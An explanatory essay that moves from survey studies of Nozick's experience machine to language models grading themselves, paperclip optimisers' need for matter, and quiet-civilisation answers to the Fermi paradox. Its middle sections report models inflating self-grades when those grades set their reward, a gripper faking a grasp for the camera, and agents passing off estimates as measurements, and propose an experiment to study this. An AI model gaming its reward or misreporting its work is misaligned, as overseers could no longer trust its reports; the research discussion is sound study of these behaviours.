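Distrust alone probably doesn't explain why most of the students refused. If the third of refusers who distrusted the machine (about 22 of 66) had trusted it and accepted, 44 of the 79 students (56%) would still have refused. If the students with overactive imaginations had also changed their minds, the figure would fall to about 47%, but it is unlikely that all of them would have.

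Philosophers are no better at following the instructions in Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality failed to imagine the scenario as described, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who chose it. Some philosophers answered that they couldn't leave a husband, a son or a girlfriend, although Nozick had asked readers to set such duties aside. Philosophers' answers to different versions of the question were only slightly more consistent than those of non-philosophers.

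Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) asked people about the experience machine and about pills, which are more familiar. Only 29% of participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their abilities. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the first pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive. The difference between the responses to that pill and to the machine therefore may not come only from distrust of strange technology. Someone could take the pill and still want real friends and real achievements, so its popularity is weak evidence that people would accept a simulation.

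### Equal pleasure

Hedonists cite these varied results as evidence that there is no widespread preference for reality (Stevenson, 2018, *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*). But Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his real one, so someone might value reality and still think Boris should give it up. Rowland tested this by making the two lives equally happy. He gave the revised question to 81 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 73 (90%) chose the real life for Boris. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

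Rowland gave participants no option to say that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist ought to give. According to the encyclopedia, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that the choice made no difference, and that indifferent people should have ticked each box about equally often. The second point implies that even if all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, only about eight of those who chose reality were too. That leaves 65 of the 81 participants (80%) with a real preference for reality.

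A preference for reality when pleasure is equal could still be very weak. Boris loses nothing by choosing reality, so even someone nearly certain that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it in case other things matter too. Philosophers call this the freebie problem.

The budget model helps to reconcile these results. Suppose a life in the machine is worth a fraction α of an equally pleasant real one. With equal pleasure, anyone whose α is even slightly below 1 chooses reality. If α is 0.5 and value rises in proportion to pleasure, the same person will choose the machine once it offers more than twice as much pleasure. So the 90% in Rowland's survey and the 55% in Weijers's are compatible, and many people may have an α between 0 and 1. We can't estimate α from the surveys because "vastly more enjoyable" doesn't specify how much more pleasure the machine offers.

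Rowland thinks De Brigard's results also show that people trade reality against pleasure, because 87% preferred the machine to prison while only 50% preferred it to Monaco. The prison answers support him, but a pleasant reality did not attract more students. A slightly smaller share chose to leave for Monaco than chose to leave when they knew nothing about the life outside.

Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people about a future in which everyone was connected to the least detailed kind of machine, which supplies pleasure without simulating a world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this future would be good. Even people willing to accept a simulated life may want it to contain something besides pleasure, which is a possible answer to Omohundro's question of why anyone would bother with the graphics.

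### Friends inside and outside

Some of what looks like a preference for reality may be a preference for particular people. Weijers later asked 140 Americans whether they should enter a machine that offered experiences vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness and disability. Each machine held only one person, so the friends inside would be simulated. 42% said they should enter. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could no longer be contacted. In this group, 68% said they should enter.

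This could mean that many people place some value on simulated friends, since the machine was now the second group's only way to have even an imitation of the friends they knew. It doesn't show that simulated friends are as good as real ones, because the real ones were no longer available. In the budget model, the simulation would be the better choice even if α were small, because no amount of the resource could produce the original.

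People who were more interested in virtual reality, or who had felt more depressed in the previous week, were more likely to accept the first machine. Weijers cautioned that he had tested many personal characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

Respondents in all these surveys considered an imaginary choice. Smith argued that people filling in a form can't put themselves in the position of someone who really faces it. According to the encyclopedia, though, a calm judgement may be a better guide to what is good for a person. That is a fair defence of using the surveys to evaluate hedonism, but a calm judgement may poorly predict what people would do. De Brigard points to virtual worlds such as *Second Life*, where users have found meaning and fulfilment. But they can log out at any time, and other people control many of the characters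 they meet.

### Language models that grade themselves

With an AI system, researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports an experiment of this kind with two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

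Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples. In every round it produced an answer and received a reward between 0 and 1, and training made outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers compared three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the reward was the model's own grade.

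The researchers first proved that an ideal reward-maximiser would always give itself full marks, for much the same reason that the agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rewires its reward channel. If honest work earns 0.2 on average, claiming full marks earns 0.8 more per round. The experiment tested whether ordinary training would produce this strategy within a few hundred rounds.

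Llama inflated its grades most clearly for summaries. In the selfgrade condition, where its own grades determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Both were about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, defined as the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries in the selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the honest condition, where the grades did not affect the reward. For film reviews, it was only about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear.

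In the honest condition, the models graded themselves in the same way but gained nothing from a high grade, so for summaries, control over the reward explains the difference of 0.37 between the two conditions. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the scoring method. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score because it uses different words from the reference, and a model that graded it fairly would then seem overconfident.

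Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, even though a correct answer earned no reward by itself in the selfgrade condition. The researchers suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and raising the grade as separate sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add small numbers, and 500 rounds of training did not destroy that ability.

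For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about whether an optimiser would simulate what it values. The models' work earned no reward, so they did not give up rewarded work for an easier substitute. Writing a high grade also takes no less computation than writing a low one, so efficiency does not explain the high grades. A grade is also just a number, like the reading on a paperclip counter, and doesn't simulate a good summary. The result supports the narrower prediction that training a system on a signal it controls can teach it to raise the signal.

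The paper cites an older case in which a system imitated the result itself. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robotic gripper to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. People judged the gripper from video, so the reward depended on the picture, as it does for an agent that uses a delusion box.

### Explaining a substituted result

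Language models sometimes report the results of tests they did not run. This looks more like simulating a valued outcome than an inflated grade does, because an invented result replaces a real one. But it could have several causes unrelated to a goal that simulations satisfy.

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent to measure the force needed to pull open each of a hundred paperclips. The agent can use a force gauge or run a program that estimates the force from the clip's shape. It returns a hundred estimates and calls them measurements. It may have done this because the grader cannot tell estimates from measurements, because it could not get the gauge to work, or because it thought the request allowed estimates. It may also have learned the habit in training, where its instruments were often simulated and any plausible number earned full marks. None of these explanations requires the agent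 to value estimates for their own sake.

A useful test would vary how hard the real action is while keeping the score fixed. De Brigard's questions come close to this with people, because the machine stays the same while life outside gets better or worse. But a prison sentence makes real life less attractive, not harder to obtain. The trained agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* went back to solving their task when the shortcut carried a modest penalty, but that penalty made the shortcut less rewarding and didn't change how hard the task was.

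In the paperclip laboratory, experimenters could give the agent 1,000 minutes of bench time and ask it to test as many clips as possible. Estimating a clip would always take one minute, while measuring it with the gauge would take 10, 25 or 50 minutes, depending on the run. The agent would know that any properly formatted report would earn full marks, regardless of how many clips it covered or how the agent got the figures. Before the experiment, the agent would have to show that it could operate the gauge at every speed, so that inability could not explain a choice to estimate.

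The budget model predicts that an agent that values an estimate at 0.05 of a measurement (α = 0.05) will choose between them according to the gauge's speed. With the fastest gauge, it can make either 100 measurements or 1,000 estimates, which are worth only 50 measurements to it, so it should measure. At 25 minutes per clip, it can make only 40 measurements, so it should switch to estimates. An agent that produces estimates out of habit should do so about equally often at every speed.

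The experimenters would also vary whether someone checks the report against the gauge's log and gives no marks for estimates. In other runs, they would state in the request that estimates do not count, but no one would check the report. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

| Why the agent substitutes estimates | The gauge becomes slower | Someone checks the log | The request rules out estimates |
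|---|---|---|---|
| The score is the same either way | Little change | Measures | Little change |
| Habit from training | Little change | May continue | May continue |
| It misunderstood the request | May estimate more | Probably measures | Measures |
| It values estimates at a fixed α | Switches once the gauge is slow enough | Continues, unless it also values the score | Continues |

An agent might also avoid a slow gauge because it has learned that short runs earn more reward, even if it doesn't value estimates. The experimenters could test this by doubling the time needed for both a measurement and an estimate. The budget model predicts no change in the agent's choice, because the ratio of the two times stays the same. An agent that had learned to prefer short runs would have more reason to estimate, because each estimate would save twice as many minutes.

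The experimenters would need about 80 independent runs in each condition to reliably detect a rise in substitution from 20% to 40%. That is over three times the number of students in each of De Brigard's groups. They would also have to make the laboratory task look like ordinary work, since advanced models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do.

Another drawback of using measurements is that a laboratory usually wants them for their information, which a good estimate may also supply. An agent could therefore choose estimates to be helpful. A stricter experiment would replace the gauge with a wire-bending machine, ask for paperclips and specify that only steel ones count. The agent could bend real clips or simulate them. If it still switched to simulation when bending became slower, with no effect on its score and no difficulty in using the machine, it would be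 much more plausible that simulated clips satisfied its goal.

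## What large-scale simulation would need, and what the sky shows

An optimiser that valued simulated paperclips as highly as steel ones would still need matter. Each bit of a simulated clip is stored as a physical state, such as the magnetisation of a patch on a disk. The computer also needs a power supply and somewhere to send its heat. Simulation may reduce the matter and energy needed for each clip, but the total depends on how many clips the optimiser wants.

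Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any digital world depends on physical infrastructure, so even an AI that placed no value on the physical world for its own sake could use matter and energy to build more computers, cool them, and launch probes to collect more of both. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in response to some people's hope that a capable AI would withdraw into a digital world and leave the physical one to humans. Humans similarly evolved without any particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet they dig giant pit mines to get metal. They don't eat silage (fermented grass), but they make a great deal of it to feed to cattle.

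Getting rid of heat can by itself require an enormous structure. A computer that ran on all of the Sun's light, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would have to radiate the same power away. At 300 kelvin a dark surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so the radiators would need the area of a sphere with 1.7 times the radius of the Earth's orbit. At the Landauer bound, this computer could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. Halving its temperature would double that rate, but the radiators would need sixteen times the area, because radiated power scales with the fourth power of temperature.

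### From steel to computronium

Suppose an optimiser wants exactly a million paperclips, and a ten-megabyte geometric model counts as one. A million steel clips weigh a tonne. A million models fill half of a 20-terabyte hard drive, which weighs about 700 grams and uses 5 watts. The optimiser might add backups and a spare power supply to make success more certain, but simulation still greatly reduces its physical footprint.

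A full drive holds two million clips, while the same weight of steel would make only 700. Simulation therefore gives nearly 3,000 times as many clips per kilogram, but an optimiser that wants as many clips as possible has no reason to stop at one drive, because each additional kilogram adds more. It would need ever more computronium instead of steel, along with the power plants and radiators to run it.

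An optimiser that wanted computers might find more of the Earth useful than one that wanted steel. Iron makes up about 5% of the mass of the Earth's crust, while oxygen and silicon make up about three quarters and could perhaps form much of a computer.

A machine that wireheads could also seek more matter. Suppose its utility is the number in its paperclip counter, whether or not the paperclips exist, and the counter can use as much memory as the machine gives it. With n bits, the largest number it can hold is 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum. The machine then has a reason to turn planets into memory so that the counter can hold a larger number.

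One reply is that the machine could use a shorter notation for numbers. Writing out 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ in binary would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe, but the expression fits in a few bytes. If the utility function accepts such expressions, changing the notation raises the count much more than adding memory does. The machine might even store a symbol for infinity, after which it could not raise the count any further.

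Whether this works depends on the software. If the machine can't change its notation, a longer expression can usually name a larger number, so memory remains useful. Changing the notation also doesn't help if the machine must simulate each clip it counts. A 64-bit counter avoids the problem because it can't exceed about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, however much memory the machine has. But the machine might build helpers whose counters have no such limit.

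### Bostrom's count of possible lives

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) compares how many biological and simulated people the same stars could support. It uses the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster could support about 10²³ at a time.

For simulated people, he assumed that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, a figure from Robert Bradbury's work on such machines. At 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, one star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay in colonising the supercluster loses about 10¹⁴ potential biological lives or 10²⁹ potential simulated ones.

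The figure for a brain comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom noted that simulating the inner workings of each synapse might take more computation. But he also expected savings, because the brain probably has many redundant parts to make up for noisy ones, and a computer could use more reliable parts. Simulating the people's surroundings also takes computing power, and how much depends on the level of detail. *Astronomical Waste* assumes this adds little.

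Most of the 10¹⁵ ratio between the two populations comes from how much starlight each is assumed to use, rather than from the efficiency of simulation. If the star is like the Sun, 10²⁵ simulated minds would use about 38 watts each, roughly twice the power of a human brain. The biological estimate assumes about as many people as could live on one planet, and the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If people built enough space habitats to use all the star's light, and needed as much light per person as on Earth, the star could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ of them. Simulation would then increase the population by a factor of about 500,000, which is still a large advantage if simulated lives count.

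Bostrom's assumption about efficiency is reasonable. It implies about 260 times as many operations per joule as today's chips perform, close to the 200-fold improvement that Forethought expects from the current type of chip. Building a computer around a star would be much harder than reaching that efficiency.

Bostrom later estimated that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives are at stake in the observable universe. This assumes that no other civilisations exist there, according to the passage quoted in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*.

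### Civilisations that turn inwards

Many stars in our galaxy are older than the Sun, and even slow spacecraft could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Some writers answer this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, by suggesting that advanced civilisations turn to computing instead of spreading visibly through space. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of proposed explanations, mentions an earlier, related idea from the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who thought much older civilisations had evolved into a kind of "superreason" that we can't perceive.

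The futurist John Smart proposed a modern version in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He argues that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", meaning smaller, denser and more efficient ways of computing, and end up in something like a black hole. He thinks black holes may be ideal places to compute, harvest energy and merge with other civilisations. Black holes would also allow a kind of travel into the future, because clocks near them run slower than clocks far away. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart adds that civilisations in such places might connect "instantly" and compare what they have learned. He has also suggested that they go on to create new universes, according to *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009).

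Smart argues by analogy with biology. Genetically identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages of development, and he thinks civilisations do too. In his view, a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a rare developmental failure. But an embryo develops reliably because it has genes from a long line of ancestors that survived and reproduced. Nobody knows of a similar line of universes, so the analogy doesn't give much reason to expect every civilisation to develop in the same way.

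A civilisation that prefers dense computers can also keep expanding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that such a civilisation could do most of its computing locally and still send probes and archives to nearby stars using few resources. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) suggests that small, slow probes could carry whole digital populations and be almost undetectable. The passengers could slow their computers to make the journey seem shorter.

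Smart makes some testable predictions. Civilisations should reliably stop emitting radio signals as they mature, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, where civilisations have had more time to disappear. However, a civilisation that destroyed itself would also stop transmitting, and nearby stellar explosions could also make life scarcer in the inner galaxy.

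Cannell reached a similar conclusion from the speed of thought. In *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, he imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human and experiences a year about every 30 seconds. Light would seem to travel 300 metres per second, and a message to a distant computer on Earth could take a subjective day or more. At a billion times human speed, light would travel 30 centimetres per subjective second, and a message to the nearest star would take more than four billion subjective years. (Cannell gives the distance as 300 centimetres, which would be right for a speed-up of a hundred million.)

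Cannell's case against expansion is mainly economic. A civilisation might wait centuries or longer for a return on a distant colony, while better computers at home could double its population much sooner and with far fewer resources. He acknowledged that faster thinking makes both investments seem slower by the same factor, so his case does not depend mainly on impatience. He accepted that space travel would make sense once hardware stopped improving.

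Hardware could reach that point quickly on a cosmic timescale. Forethought estimates that ordinary computing can become about three million times more efficient, or 22 doublings. Increasing humanity's energy use to the Sun's whole output would take another 44 doublings. A civilisation that doubled its computing every two years would complete all of these in about 130 years. Reversible computing might allow further growth, but limits on memory would remain. By then, a probe would take a negligible share of the civilisation's resources.

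Readers of Cannell's post raised other objections. A fast mind could sleep through the wait, and how much it values the future may depend more on how long it expects to live than on how fast it thinks. A civilisation might also want colonies as insurance against a disaster such as a supernova. The most important objection was that a few expanding groups would eventually control most of the resources even if everyone else stayed home. One reader pointed out that nothing in the argument would restrain a paperclip maximiser.

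### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced civilisations might be aestivating, or lying dormant until the expanding universe cools. The least energy needed to erase a bit, known as the Landauer bound, is proportional to temperature. The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin, but in a little over a trillion years it will fall below about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the permanent minimum that the accelerating expansion sets for the surroundings. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. On this reasoning, the Earth's mass converted to energy would power more irreversible computing in the far future than all the matter in the observable universe could power now.

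The hypothesis assumes that some civilisations matured long before ours, could spread over large volumes of space and hold them, and solved their internal coordination problems. It also assumes that at least some of them choose to sleep, and that sleeping leaves few visible traces. Such a civilisation would expand briefly, leave machines to guard its resources, and wait. It would need a low discount rate, but if it could pause its own computers, it might experience the wait as an instant.

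The gain of 10³⁰ is a theoretical maximum. At the final temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider a working temperature of 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain will then be about 300 million.

If the civilisation has to finish within 10³³ years, before its protons decay, it must use energy faster. Its own waste heat would then keep it at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin, limiting the gain to a factor of about 400,000. (The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, but its figures for power, time and temperature imply about 2 × 10⁹⁰.) Nobody has observed proton decay, so this deadline may not exist.

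Memory benefits less from the cold than erasure does. The paper estimates that a supercluster could store 10⁶¹ bits at today's temperature and about 10⁶⁹ in the far future, when the size of particles becomes the practical limit. An optimiser that only wanted its simulated clips to exist would therefore have much less to gain from waiting than one that wanted to run irreversible computations.

### The reply from Bennett, Hanson and Riedel

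Bennett, who devised the reversible computer, wrote *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They argue that the resource needed to erase bits is negentropy, not energy. Negentropy is the difference between a system's entropy and the most entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of memory at any time, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

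The original paper did not specify a full model, but its conclusion holds in one built later to fill that gap. In this model, a computer's memory tape fills with random bits as the computer corrects its errors. A store of energy can do work but can't absorb entropy, so the entropy from erasing the tape has to go into the background radiation. By the Landauer bound, the minimum work this takes falls as the radiation cools, so the same energy can erase more bits later.

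The real universe is full of objects that can absorb entropy, because they are not yet in equilibrium with one another. Consider two one-kilogram blocks of iron, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 200. An ideal heat engine can run on the temperature difference between them and use the work to move entropy from a computer's memory into the colder block. When both blocks reach 300 kelvin, their total entropy has risen by about 53 joules per kelvin, which is the entropy of 5.5 × 10²⁴ random bits. This amount doesn't depend on the temperature of space, so the computer gains nothing by waiting.

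Waiting could help only after a civilisation had used up all such differences within the matter it controlled. Suppose that this matter is all at a temperature T_R, has a constant heat capacity C, and can exchange heat with background radiation at a lower temperature T. It can then power the erasure of

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)) bits.

If the matter is at 3 kelvin and the background is at 1 kelvin, the last bracketed term in the formula is about 0.9. If the background has cooled to 0.001 kelvin, the term is about 2,990. A patient civilisation can therefore erase about 3,300 times as many bits as a greedy one that starts at 1 kelvin. The greedy one gains almost nothing from later cooling if it uses each tiny temperature difference as it appears, because halving the size of the steps doubles their number but cuts the erasures in each to a quarter, so the total halves.

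Even at this stage, the civilisation can trap some of the background radiation in an insulated container instead of waiting. The trapped radiation is colder than the civilisation's other matter, so an engine can run between them. The entropy goes into radiation that the civilisation still controls, so it can reverse the process later and lose nothing. It can keep doing this until it runs out of matter for containers. The falling temperature of the universe is therefore another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter the civilisation can't use as a source of power.

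Running a computer slowly wastes less energy, but Bennett and colleagues point out that errors then have more time to occur during each operation. If errors occur at a steady rate, this trade-off determines the best speed for computing but not the best date to start.

Bennett and colleagues note that the same argument applies to a civilisation that wants to arrange matter rather than compute, for example to make works of art the size of a galaxy. It therefore applies to steel paperclips too, so the cooling of the universe is no special reason to simulate them. The model leaves out some features of the expanding universe, such as the thinning of the radiation, and its builders were unsure whether waiting would help in a more realistic model. But their main objection doesn't depend on those details, and it removes the thermodynamic reason for sleeping in a universe that still has hot stars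 and cold dust.

### What an empty sky can show

Sandberg and colleagues accept that a sleeping civilisation would still want to prevent large losses. Letting stars burn would waste little of the total mass-energy, because stars turn only about 0.07% of their mass into light and other radiation. By the negentropy account, though, letting starlight escape into space wastes a valuable temperature difference. A civilisation might also stop massive stars from collapsing into black holes, or bring distant galaxies together before the expansion of the universe separates them. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that gathering galaxies could give a supercluster about 2,700 times its present mass. This would be very visible, and nobody has seen anything like it, so they conclude that any sleepers near us must have little interest in gathering distant matter.

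A post with the same title as the paper, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argues that the paper's conclusions are probably wrong because sleepers would still want to collect dust and stars that might escape from their galaxies. A commenter adds that civilisations which spread and use resources early would outgrow those that wait. Sandberg and colleagues had acknowledged that a single unusual civilisation could ruin this kind of explanation. They answered that the sleepers' guards could stop others from expanding, but the guards would have to work reliably for a very long time.

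Many other explanations predict the same empty sky. Life or intelligence may be extremely rare, civilisations may destroy themselves, or gamma-ray bursts may repeatedly wipe out life across large parts of the galaxy. Older civilisations may be watching us in secret. Stephen Webb's 2015 book on the Fermi paradox covers seventy-five proposed solutions.

An empty sky doesn't help anyone choose between two explanations that both predict it with certainty. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to civilisations being very rare, 10% to their being common but computing quietly, and 40% to their being common and expanding visibly. If visible expansion would still leave our sky empty one time in ten, seeing an empty sky reduces its probability from 40% to about 6%. The probability of quiet computing rises from 10% to about 16%, and that of rarity from 50% to 78%, so rarity remains five times as likely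 as quiet computing.

An empty sky is better evidence against particular kinds of activity than against civilisations in general. Computers running at 300 kelvin on most of a galaxy's starlight would glow strongly in the infrared, so a galaxy without that glow probably doesn't contain them. It could still have inhabitants who run colder computers or use little energy.

Even if astronomers found a quiet computing civilisation, its goal might be mathematical. If a machine in a distant galaxy had turned a whole planet into steel paperclips, our telescopes would be very unlikely to detect it.
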